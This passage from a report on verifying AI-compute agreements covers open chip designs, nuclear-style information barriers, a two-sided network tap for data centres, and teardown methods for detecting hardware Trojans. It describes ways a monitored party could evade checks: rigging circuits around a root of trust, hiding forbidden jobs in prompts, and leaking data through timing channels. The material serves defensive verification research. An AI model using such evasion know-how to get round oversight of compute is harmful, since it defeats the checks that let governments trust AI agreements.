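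Jane Street's contest is encouraging for open designs, because hundreds of people without access to the designers worked out a chip's function from its geometry. But the contest was much easier than a real audit. The chip was tiny and had an answer to find, and the file included the names of the standard gates. The solvers also worked from the design file and didn't have to show that a physical chip matched it.

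In one entry, Alejandro Soto Franco's simulation reproduced the puzzle's sample output even though it modeled one type of gate incorrectly. Those gates should always output 1, but his model left them at 0. This disabled the rule against touching stars, so the model would have accepted wrong answers. He found the mistake by running more inputs through a second, unrelated simulator. Two governments auditing a joint design could do the same with separate teams and tools, and investigate every difference between their results.

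### Factories with published rules

The puzzle chip used SKY130, a 130 nm process from the US foundry SkyWater and one of the few with a public design kit. The others Buterin names are GF180, a 180 nm process from GlobalFoundries, and a 130 nm process from the German institute IHP. ICsprout's 55 nm process is only partly open, and its layout information is meant for research and prototypes. According to CoinGape, SkyWater's documentation still describes the open SKY130 kit as an experimental preview that is not for production. Minfin adds that some manufacturing steps stay closed on all of these processes.

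Making a small open chip has become cheap. The Singapore company wafer.space combines many customers' designs on shared GF180 wafers, and its *Budget silicon manufacturing* lists a price of $2,000 for 1,000 chips of the smallest size, for orders placed by the end of September 2026. Tiny Tapeout's *FOSSCOMM 2026* (2026) lists seven shared runs for that year across the SkyWater, IHP and GlobalFoundries processes. At these prices, checking the chips could cost far more than making them, even if a small chip on an old process is cheaper to image than the military chips in NDIA's estimate. Shared runs also involve another company, which merges the designs and so handles every customer's layout. Two governments could avoid this by paying for their own wafers.

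The free design tools have proved less stable than the processes. Efabless, the company behind an important set of them, shut down, and volunteers continued from a copy of its code. LibreCores (2026) reports that the tools' successor, LibreLane, reached version 3.0 in April 2026 and that designers have already used it for IHP and GF180 chips. An agreement meant to last for decades would need its own archive of the exact tools. Both sides could then convert the source code to a layout using the same version, settings and design kit, and compare the files, as they would with a reproducible build of firmware. Inspectors would still have to check the foundry's routine changes to the layout.

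Old processes also limit what a chip can do. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes in 512 bits every 64 clock cycles. At an assumed 200 million cycles per second, it handles 1.6 gigabits per second, so a tap on a 100-gigabit link would need about 63 of these circuits running in parallel. That is probably feasible even at 130 nm. Receiving the signal from the cable is likely to be harder because the receiving circuits have to run much faster. The designers might have to buy a commercial receiver, which would be a black box in the path of all the data.

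Buterin thinks open manufacturing could eventually reach about 25 nm, still far too coarse for leading AI chips. He expects the market to split into fast closed chips and slower open ones for uses where security matters most. Taps, sensors and signing chips could be open, but an AI accelerator that both sides can inspect down to its layout is not a realistic prospect.

### Open roots of trust

The most advanced open security chip comes from OpenTitan, a project that Google started in 2019 and the British nonprofit lowRISC manages. The chip, Earl Grey, serves as the root of trust for a larger machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Open-Source Security Chip Released* reports that the OpenTitan coalition announced it in 2024, after five years of work, as the first commercial chip with open-source security built in. Early in 2025, Google said that the chipmaker Nuvoton had started making production chips.

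OpenTitan shows that competing companies can design a security chip in public and get it made. Anyone can read its source code and tests, but the foundry's design kit and the finished layout remain private. A verifier could therefore search the design for a backdoor, but couldn't check an individual OpenTitan Earl Grey chip against a public layout. Two governments using the design in an agreement would have to obtain the layout under a contract or move the design to an open manufacturing process, where the chip would run more slowly and need new testing.

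AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a similar project, Caliptra, in 2022, and the first full version of the design followed in 2024. Caliptra is an open root of trust that companies can build into their own processors, including AI chips, where a verifier would most like to have one. But customers get it only inside a closed chip, so they have to rely on the maker's assurance that the version in the silicon matches the published design.

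In 2025 Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, with James Petrie and Onni Aarne, called for AI verification hardware that is open from the start. Their flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) combines a guarantee processor, which monitors how an AI chip is used and can enforce agreed rules, with a tamper-resistant enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip. The AI chip can remain proprietary, but the whole guarantee system would be open source, so that rival governments could audit it and later agree on new rules for it. This division is sensible because the open part is small enough to read. However, flexHEG is a design programme, and the processor would still depend on what the closed AI chip sends it.

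### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing a chip design lets anyone look for its weak points, and a flaw in silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip. Supporters of open hardware respond with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. IEEE Spectrum gives this principle as one reason the companies in OpenTitan chose a security chip for their joint project.

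Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who is building an open security chip, writes on his blog, bunniestudios, that in his experience people fear an attack more the less they understand it. He finds that the most feared attacks tend to be the ones attackers have the fewest chances to carry out. Engineers worry about someone reading keys out of a chip with a focused ion beam, while ordinary user error hardly frightens anyone. His reasoning fits consumer products better than a treaty. Under a treaty, the prover may be a state that owns such equipment and has the device in its building for years, so expensive attacks that are rare elsewhere are among the likely ones.

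Keeping the design secret would be a poor defence against the prover. In a joint project, the prover's engineers help design the device, so they already know where the keys are. Publishing the design mainly informs outsiders, such as criminals and third states. The verifier therefore has to rely on the enclosure and on keys that it can replace.

Publishing a chip's complete layout leaves split manufacturing and logic locking of little use, because both depend on keeping part of the design from the foundry. The two governments could share the design only with each other, but a foundry under the prover's control would probably still learn it, and the verifier would lose the outside reviewers. Publishing seems better in most cases, provided that inspectors can examine the finished chips.

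### Who would read the design

A published design may still go unstudied. The xz backdoor got into the official releases of software that anyone could read. Chips have fewer potential reviewers than software, partly because chip designers train under confidentiality agreements. Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* describes how Thomas Kramer, who later helped found the Free Silicon Foundation, had to sign one as a student at ETH Zurich to use the homework software for a chip-design course.

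Larger designs also take longer to review. If a careful reviewer gets through 150 lines an hour, 10,000 lines take about 67 hours and a million lines take more than three years of full-time work. No one would sustain that much attention for so long without pay, so an agreement would need to hire reviewers on both sides, and probably offer rewards to outsiders as well. The Jane Street contest suggests that a well-made challenge can attract hundreds of capable people to a tedious task. Kütt and colleagues had a similar challenge in mind for IBX, as a follow-up to the 2015 contest in which programmers hid cheats in warhead-checking software. Organisers could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the design and count how many reviewers find it, which would give the two governments a measure of how good the review is.

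Joint development has an advantage over ordinary open source in detecting backdoors because at least one group of readers, the rival's engineers, has a strong motive to find them. The main dangers are flaws that both sides miss and flaws that one side finds and keeps secret for later use. Outside reviewers are most useful against these.

### An open block in a closed chip

An open part may work exactly as published and still protect nothing, because closed circuits around it control what it receives. Suppose an AI chip contains an exact copy of Caliptra. Another circuit in the same chip could give Caliptra the approved firmware to measure and then run something else. Or, like Eclypsium's attack, it could change the model's weights in memory after the measurement. In either case, Caliptra would sign an accurate report of what it measured, but the report would not match what the chip was running.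 The tampered Ledger wallets had a similar flaw, since they contained a genuine secure chip with a malicious component beside it.

Huang describes a subtler version, in which the chip contains memory that isn't in the published design. On bunniestudios, he explains that a designer could keep this memory switched off until software sends the right sequence of data words, so a program that scans every address would miss it. Its power draw would be indistinguishable from normal variation between chips. Malicious code could remain there while the device measured or erased all its documented memory. Huang's own open chip, the Baochip-1x, lets owners check how much memory the silicon contains with infrared imaging.

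Most makers of security chips give users no way to inspect them. Huang built his Precursor, an open handheld device, around an FPGA, although a dedicated security chip would have been much cheaper. In bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, he says he did this because users can't inspect security chips and so can't tell a real one from a fake. An open device built around such a chip would still keep its secrets in a part that users can't inspect.

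The Los Alamos rule works for all these cases because it covers the whole device. An open block doesn't count if anything the other party can't understand can change its inputs, outputs or memory. A separate tap or sensor could pass this test if its designers accept old manufacturing processes and modest speed. A verification feature inside a commercial AI chip would fail, even if the maker published all of the feature's source code.

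## The case for keeping complex chips out of the trusted part

Supplier vetting and open designs are meant to show that a chip is clean. Some researchers doubt that anyone can show this for a complex chip. They would rather build systems that give the right answer and keep secrets even when some of their chips are malicious.

Advocates of keeping complex chips out of the trusted part draw their main evidence from nuclear arms control, where engineers have worked on information barriers since the late 1980s. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed the main prototypes and found that all of them relied on fairly complex hardware or software. None had satisfied both host and inspector. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that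 the United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

Thirty years without success is a bad sign, though perhaps not as bad as it looks. No treaty has yet required one state to confirm that another has dismantled its warheads, so no government has had a deadline or a large budget for finishing such a device. But the problem is also technically hard, because a search that finds no Trojan may have missed one. Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore adopts the rule that each side treats any chip it did not make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

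A designer who accepts that rule can use parts simple enough to check one by one, let each side watch what the other's chips send out, or give the same task to several chips and compare their results.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their second information barrier, IBX II, around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. It runs at 1 MHz. Its features are about 8 micrometres wide, roughly 60 times the width of those made with the 130 nm processes that have public design kits.

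The device measures gamma rays with a sodium-iodide crystal, which gives off a flash of light for each ray it absorbs. The electronics turn each flash into a voltage pulse, and the processor sorts the pulses by height into 256 channels. It stops after 262,144 counts (2^18), which takes two to three minutes at the rate that inspectors would expect. Then it merges the channels into twelve broad energy bins and compares them with a template recorded from a trusted object:

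χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢ is the measured count in bin *i*, *T*ᵢ is the template's count, and the sum runs over the twelve bins. If the object matches, the counts differ only by chance and the total stays small. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the valid object and added a weak caesium-137 source to make an invalid one. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, roughly two typed pages of text.

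Glaser and colleagues later applied the twelve-bin test to a 4.5 kg ball of plutonium. A valid object's χ² should exceed 30 by chance in about one of every 1,000 measurements, and all 100 of their measurements stayed below 30. This is good evidence against frequent false alarms on real weapons material. They measured only this ball, so the results don't show whether the test would catch an altered one.

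They also moved the template from electronic memory to a punched card, because a simple electromechanical reader is easier to authenticate than a memory chip. The system displays a hash of the card when inspectors first validate it against a trusted warhead. Inspectors check that the hash is the same at each later inspection, so the host can't swap the card. The host fills 208 of the card's 512 bits with values it chooses, which stops inspectors from recovering the template by hashing guesses until one matches.

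### Could someone have rigged an old chip?

To build a useful Trojan, an attacker needs some idea of what the chip will do. A Trojan in a 6502 processor made in 1980 would have to detect when a program written decades later was comparing two gamma-ray spectra, and then change the result. The chip's small size and low speed also leave little room for hidden functions. Hobbyists have also studied it closely. One group reconstructed the entire circuit from photographs of the silicon, and another built a working copy from individual transistors.

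This argument holds only for chips that really are old. The 6502 is still in production and its circuit is public, so an attacker could make a modern imitation and put it in an old package with an old date code. If transistor count scales with process density, a 130 nm chip the size of the original could hold about 16 million transistors. That is plenty for a faithful copy of the 6502 plus a second computer that overrides it when triggered. The imitation would pass every functional test until it was triggered.

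The 6502's features are large enough to see under an ordinary light microscope, so an inspector who opened an imitation would find a dense modern circuit instead of the original design. A more careful attacker might keep a genuine 6502 and hide a second chip in the package, but an X-ray would probably show that. The two sides could also buy old stock from many unconnected sellers, which would force an attacker to plant a great many fakes in advance. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare their processors with the known circuit using X-ray microscopy, and suggested confirming the age or origin of the parts. They had done neither when they published, so nobody has shown that this defence works in practice.

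The commercial converter that turns IBX II's detector pulses into numbers also needs attention, as does the closed module that supplies the high voltage. An altered converter could change the readings before they reached the processor, and using an old processor would not prevent this. Kütt and Glaser say that simple parts could replace the high-voltage module.

### Circuits with nothing to program

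A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has gone further and removed the processor. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a measuring circuit from about 500 separate components, mostly common resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. The circuit has no firmware, and inspectors can X-ray or test each component against the published circuit diagram.

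The system sends neutrons through an object and times their arrival, which indicates their energy because slower neutrons arrive later. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive around the matching time, then counts those in a second window where neither uranium isotope absorbs strongly. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. It was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. This result comes from two days when the neutron source was stable. On other occasions, the source's output varied by more than 15% within a day.

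Only 15 components carry the detector's raw signal, so the host knows where a leak of secret data could start. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component at the factory or during shipping. A transistor's case could conceal a tiny chip, though its three connections would give it few ways to sense or change anything. The study doesn't cover the detector, the high-voltage supply or the neutron generator, which would each need separate authentication.

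Even the detector can work without electronics. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used neutron detectors made of superheated droplets to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

These methods suit warheads because a warhead sits still, and a detector a metre away would typically record only about 2,000 gamma rays a second. IBX II takes about 50 microseconds to record one pulse, so it can record up to 20,000 a second. A 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, or 12,500 bytes per clock cycle of a 6502, so no vintage processor could hash its traffic. Old or discrete parts might work in a tamper alarm, or in a simple sensor that compares a chip's power draw with a fixed limit. They would also be awkward to adapt when the rules changed.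 Kowitt and colleagues' circuit, for example, needs physical changes before it can measure something else.

### Two sides watching the same light

A network tap needs fast modern chips, so Cankaya, Jakub Kryś, Jonathan Ng, Luke Marks and Felix Krückel designed their tap so that the two sides never have to trust the same chip. They first called it the border patrol device and later the Secure Gateway Device.

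The arrangement relies on data travelling as light through glass fibre. A *passive splitter* divides the light in a fibre into two copies of the signal. One type is two strands of fibre fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other, and another is a piece of etched glass. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that neither type contains transistors or firmware, which makes them far easier to inspect than a chip. An *optical isolator* lets light through in only one direction, so whoever receives a copy can't send anything back along the fibre.

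The hashing then works like this:

1. The verifier supplies a processor that hashes the traffic entering and leaving the data centre.
2. The hashes leave for the verifier on one fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy.
3. The prover hashes the same traffic on its own processor and compares the results. If the verifier's processor has added or changed a single bit, the two will differ.

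The prover can see everything that the verifier's processor sends, so it doesn't have to open the processor. The verifier therefore doesn't have to rely on a device that the prover has had in private for a week. Open designs for taps would probably have to include a closed commercial part to receive the light. This arrangement eases that problem because each side brings its own receiver, which only that side has to trust.

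Comparing hashes doesn't stop all leaks, because a sender can also hide a message in how the data travels. It might vary the light's wavelength in a way the other side's receiver doesn't register, or delay some packets slightly. Cankaya notes that timing alone could carry up to 81,913 bits per second on a 1-gigabit link with full-sized packets. The prover could use these methods to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, and the verifier's processor could use them to pass on the prover's secrets.

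An extra component, the *active warden*, receives each packet, holds it for perhaps 10 milliseconds, and sends it on in the original order at full speed. This removes any pattern in the timing or the light. The warden also overwrites parts of the packet's header that a sender could otherwise fill freely, for instance by setting all padding to zero. Neither side has to trust the warden, because each has its own device to check whether the packets come out as agreed. A similar component re-times the hashes on the link to the verifier.

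### Random numbers that neither side controls

The warden can't set every field to zero. Some connections must begin with an unpredictable number, because an outsider who guessed it could insert false data. If the prover chose these numbers, it could encode a message in them. If the verifier chose them, it might be able to break into the prover's connections.

The two sides therefore use a *coin-flip protocol*. The prover's device picks a long random number *a*, and the verifier's picks *b*. Each sends the other a hash of its number, which fixes the choice without revealing it. Only when both hashes have arrived do the devices reveal *a* and *b*, and each checks that the other's number matches its hash. They then combine the two numbers in a way agreed beforehand. A simple method compares them bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ:

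*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

The prover has to fix *a* before it learns *b*, so if *b* is truly random, every value of *r* is equally likely, whatever the prover does. The same holds the other way round, so *r* is random as long as at least one device is honest.

The device that reveals its number last can work out *r* before the other does. If the result is unfavorable, it could fake a breakdown to force a new draw, which would give it a little influence over the numbers. The two sides would have to log every failed draw and investigate if there were too many.

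The devices run the protocol in advance and store the results in a queue, which the warden has to use in strict order. Each side then knows exactly which number belongs in which packet, so the warden can't hide information in its choice of numbers. The verifier's device inside the data centre also learns these numbers, so the prover is safe only while that device has no unmonitored way to send them out.

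### What the border patrol device leaves open

The traffic looks manageable. Cankaya's team considered a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs that sends customers 200 million tokens a second, each in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes. The wrappers alone come to 320 gigabits per second, and the team estimates that 400 gigabits per second would be enough for all the traffic. Cankaya says that commercial network cards and FPGAs costing a few thousand dollars can process more than 800 gigabits per second. But the estimate is for a text service, and a data centre that produced video or moved training data in and out could need much more.

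So far, though, the team has tested the device only in a software simulation. The components are all established technology, so the main untested question is whether they work together without gaps. The field is young and has few people who could test this. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the development of technical demonstrations as still in its infancy.

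A more basic limit is that the device controls what leaves the data centre much better than what enters it. Customers can write anything in a prompt, and a warden that reworded prompts to destroy hidden messages might also spoil the answers. The prover could therefore hide instructions for a forbidden job in ordinary-looking requests, and the job would run. The device is meant to stop the results from leaving. That would seriously hinder someone trying to steal a terabyte of weights, but it would do much less to stop a job with a short answer, since a leak of one bit per second would carry 1,000 characters in a little over two hours. Cankaya leaves such cases to later work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the machines inside the data centre to record some of the computation.

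The scheme also relies on physical security instead of trust in chips. Every cable has to pass through the device, so someone must watch the building for an extra fibre, a hidden radio or a disk in a visitor's pocket. The verifier's processor might contain a radio, so the prover would want to keep it in a shielded room. These are ordinary security tasks, and people from both sides can do them together without seeing a chip's design. But the work lasts as long as the agreement and covers only data centres the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computers out of scope.

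Each side also still needs a processor that it can independently trust. Under the strict rule in Cankaya's working draft, that processor must be made in the side's own country. Few countries can make chips that are fast enough for this work, so most members of an agreement would have to borrow an ally's processor or find some other source of confidence.

### The same task on rival chips

One way to gain confidence in the hardware is to buy it from suppliers who are unlikely to collude with each other. Cankaya proposes building each tap from several minimal devices with separate supply chains. The devices hash the same traffic, and the tap's owner compares the results. Hashing is well suited to this because each input has only one correct hash, and comparing two hashes takes a far simpler circuit than computing them.

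Comparing the chips' hashes during use can also catch tampering that testing beforehand would miss. A tester has almost no chance of hitting an eight-byte trigger by accident, but the attacker has to send the trigger in operation, and the altered chip then gives a different hash from its neighbours. An attacker who rigged all the chips separately would still need them to produce the same false hash at the same time.

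The attacker also has to avoid detection every time. If each use of a Trojan carries a 5% risk of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once in 50 uses is about 92%. Cankaya's draft relies on this reasoning because a government that wants to cheat on an agreement while staying in it must never be caught. The main reason for doubt, which the draft also gives, is that a government can practise on copies of the equipment at home and attack only when the method works reliably.

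A mismatch might come from a Trojan, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. With two chips, the owner can't tell which one is wrong. With three, the owner could accept the majority's answer, but then two dishonest suppliers could outvote an honest one. Requiring all three to agree would let any one supplier cause alarms whenever it likes. The draft calls for tests to learn what ordinary faults look like, then an agreed series of steps that reveal more each time and end in a finding of error or malice.

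Redundancy fails when the chips share a flaw. Rival brands may license the same circuit block, use the same design software or order from the same foundry. Suppose each of three chips has an independent 10% chance of containing its own Trojan. The chance that all three are bad is then 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 2% chance that a block they share is malicious, the risk rises to about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the block. Buying a fourth brand with the same block would hardly change that figure. It would help more to find out what the brands have in common, but that requires some of the vetting that redundancy was meant to avoid.

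Comparing the chips' outputs also misses a payload that leaks secrets without changing the output. All three chips would report the correct hash while one of them sent out a key by radio or through small changes in its power draw. Adding chips makes such a leak more likely. If each has a 10% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of three leaks is 27%. Redundancy therefore strengthens authentication but weakens certification, unless the design also blocks the channels a leak could use. The border patrol device's splitters and re-timing do this for the fibre, while radio and power lines need shielding and filters.

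The method is even weaker for checking AI work itself. Chips from different makers round numbers differently, so two untampered machines running the same model can give slightly different results. The larger system Cankaya describes therefore reruns the work on a clone of the prover's hardware, where the results should match closely, and also compares the prover's results more loosely with those from a machine the verifier controls. That second comparison has to tolerate small differences, so a Trojan in the prover's chips could make changes small enough to pass as rounding differences.

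## Can a teardown find a tampered chip?

Whichever approach the two sides choose, someone eventually has to look inside the hardware. Even if they agree on every gate of a joint design, they still need to know that the factory built it as drawn. If they use a vintage processor, they need to check that its package doesn't contain a modern imitation, and if they use an optical splitter, that it really is plain glass. A *teardown* means taking a device apart to compare its contents with what the maker declared. Inspectors usually work from the outside in, because the outer steps are cheap and leave the device working. The last step, removing a chip's layers to image them under an electron microscope, destroys the chip.

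### Opening the case

To check a network tap, an inspector opens the case and compares the board with the declared parts list and with photographs of an approved board. Extra parts, missing parts and wrong markings all need an explanation. The work takes little more than a screwdriver and a magnifying glass, and the device survives unless its case breaks when opened. Trezor confirmed two of the implants in its wallets from the owners' photographs alone, but a specialist had to work out how the implants in Ledger wallets captured the owners' secrets.

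Finding an undeclared part is easier than working out why it is there. In 2025, the Slovenian researcher Matej Kovačič described a tiny microphone in the NanoKVM, a cheap Chinese device for controlling a computer remotely, and the story spread as one about a hidden listening device. The manufacturer, Sipeed, had built the product on one of its general-purpose boards, whose public specifications list the microphone. Buyers could reasonably complain that nobody had told them about it, but its presence was not evidence that anyone had planted it to spy.

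In March 2025, the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a radio chip in more than a billion devices, then changed its description to a "hidden feature". It had found 29 undocumented commands by studying the chip's software. Espressif, which makes the chip, said they were debugging commands that nobody could trigger by radio. To avoid such disputes, an agreement would need lists of parts and commands that include everything left over from a bought-in board or chip, even if the device never uses it.

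A visual check fails when an attacker swaps a part for one that looks the same. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls surveying memory cards to find out why a batch of products was faulty. Every card had the same brand and capacity on its label, but when he dissolved the plastic with acid, he found a wide variety of chips inside. He suspected that some cards came from unauthorised production runs.

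### X-rays of boards and packages

Inspectors can X-ray a chip package without opening it to see the size of the silicon chip and the position of the fine wires that connect it to the package's contacts. They should notice a second chip in the package, or a chip of the wrong size. They can also X-ray a whole device and compare the image with one of an approved copy. The modem and undersized battery in the Ledger wallets would probably have stood out in such a comparison, even with the case closed.

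But Huang points out that silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays that airport scanners use, so the image shows little of the circuit itself. A malicious chip with the same dimensions and wiring as the genuine one would look much the same.

*X-ray ptychography* uses far more intense X-rays and calculates a picture of the transistors from the way they scatter the beam, without destroying the chip. However, it needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, and the world has only a few. The chip also has to travel there and back, so someone could tamper with it after the inspection. Escorts from both sides could accompany a handful of chips, but sending thousands of taps through a shared scientific instrument is unrealistic.

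### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Huang's own method, IRIS, works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. A lamp shines through the back of the chip, the metal closest to the transistors reflects the light, and a camera records the pattern. The chip stays soldered to its board and keeps working.

The equipment is cheap because ordinary camera sensors can detect a little light at these wavelengths. At 1,000 nm, a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 mm of silicon lets about a tenth of the light through. The signal is therefore about 1% as strong as in visible light. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for the difference. Huang used infrared LEDs and consumer cameras without their usual infrared-blocking filters. An earlier team imaged a chip in a similar way with a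 machine that cost roughly a million dollars.

IRIS shows a chip's large structures clearly enough for inspectors to count the memories, data converters and input-output circuits. Huang expects they could also measure a memory's size to within a few rows or columns, even on processes below 10 nm. They could therefore rule out a large undocumented memory of the kind he has warned about. Individual gates are too small to make out. His most detailed image has about 1.13 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this light, while a typical gate on a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall.

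Huang proposes closing this gap by combining IRIS with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan could defeat a simple self-test with extra circuitry that supplies the correct answers. If the test mixes stored data from the chip's normal operation into its answer, the extra circuitry must store the same data, which takes up more space. With enough data in the test, the extra circuitry would be large enough to change the infrared image. Huang estimates that a few bits might be enough on a 28 nm process, although the designers might also need to measure signal delays to stop an attacker from scattering the extra circuitry across the chip. This is a rough calculation, and he did not try the method on an altered chip.

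The method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed, as it is in many phone chips and large processors. Many other chips are enclosed in opaque plastic, but the designers of a tap could choose a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Inspectors could then photograph every installed tap at each visit and compare the pictures with those from the day of installation, which no destructive method allows.

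### The red team and the blue team

Finding a change to a single gate requires an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos et al., 2023) provides the best public evidence on how well this works. It tested the method on four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes.

The red team had to create differences between the chips and their layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate and, because nobody could alter them after manufacture, he altered copies of the layout files. For the blue team, which had to find the differences without knowing where they were, the effect was the same as if the foundry had departed from the layout.

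Each chip differed from the altered file at ten random positions. The differences were in *standard cells*, the small ready-made patterns that designers assemble into a chip, each usually performing one logical function. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, which occupies gaps and computes nothing. In the other six, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file.

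The blue team ground down each chip from the back and etched away the remaining silicon to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are. An electron microscope took several thousand pictures per chip. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the layout and cropped out an image of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for *vias*, tiny metal connections that appear as bright dots, in places where the layout had filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type listed in the layout.

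| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
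| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Software time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. At one minute per false alarm, a person could check them all in less than nine hours. Debris or dust affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, so Ruhr University Bochum suggests that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

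These results are impressive, but each chip had few changes to find. A method that caught only 61% of replaced cells would find six out of six about 5% of the time. The combined result for the three larger processes is stronger evidence. The method found all 30 changes, which suggests a detection rate above about 90% for changes of this kind.

An attacker would also choose changes more carefully than a random selection does. The pictures cover only the chip's lowest layer, so they would not show a Trojan that rerouted wires higher up and left the cells alone. To find it, inspectors would have to remove and image the wiring layers as well, which makes the work slower and more expensive.

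### Cells that look the same

The 2023 experiment did not establish whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images or from cells that look too similar. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). Puschner, Moos and colleagues had published those images along with the layouts and software. The 2026 study used no new chips, so it was a re-analysis and not an independent replication.

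Their method reduces each type of cell to the positions of its vias. It takes up to 50 examples of a type, lines them up and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, which removes nearly all the dust and noise. It then scores how similar two types are:

similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells

In one comparison, 12 of 16 vias matched, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical. To check a cell, the software tests whether another cell type fits it clearly better than the type in the layout.

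The new method found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three that the blue team had missed, so those misses were not caused by identical cells. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright specks in the pictures for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together because they fail for different reasons.

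They then searched for the cells that an intelligent attacker would choose. On the 28 nm process, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 90 and 40 nm processes each had one such pair, and the closest pair on the 65 nm process had a similarity of 0.97. Most of the lookalike pairs were a cell and its logical opposite, which outputs 1 whenever the other outputs 0. The average similarity between cells was also higher at 28 nm (0.5) than on the older processes (0.35 to 0.37).

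Better pictures of the same layer can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. The 2023 software also used other features in the pictures, but it still mostly failed on the closest pairs. Imaging the first layer of wiring would distinguish some lookalikes, though probably not the logical opposites, whose contacts are in the same places.

Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, to see how much damage such swaps could do. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, disabled the check on what a program is allowed to do, so every program had full control of the machine. They simulated the altered design but did not manufacture it. This Trojan has no trigger, so a test program that tried something forbidden would reveal it at once. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps, each of which inspectors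 might notice.

Designers can defend against this by leaving the lookalike cells out of the chip and building the same functions from other cells. Excluding all nine affected types from the 28 nm version of Ibex increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A foundry could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell in the design. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to make sure that no two cells in a library share a via pattern.

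This defence suits a joint design on an open process. Anyone with a factory's full design kit can compare its cells by computer, without taking a chip apart, and the kit for a process such as SKY130 is public. The study didn't cover 130 nm processes, but even the 90 nm process had one identical pair, so the two governments should compare the cells before they agree on a layout.

### Altered doping and analog Trojans

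Becker and colleagues' Trojan changes only the dopants in existing transistors and leaves every via in place, so neither method for reading the back of the chip would detect it. Huang lists such changes as invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopes.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) contradict him about the microscope. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, they made the two types of dopant visible with both an electron microscope and a focused ion beam. They attribute this to *passive voltage contrast*, an effect engineers already use to find faults in chips. The beam leaves electric charge on the exposed metal contacts. How much of it drains away depends on the silicon underneath, so contacts above different dopants look brighter or darker. In their image of the contact layer, the hidden circuit appears as brighter and darker dots.

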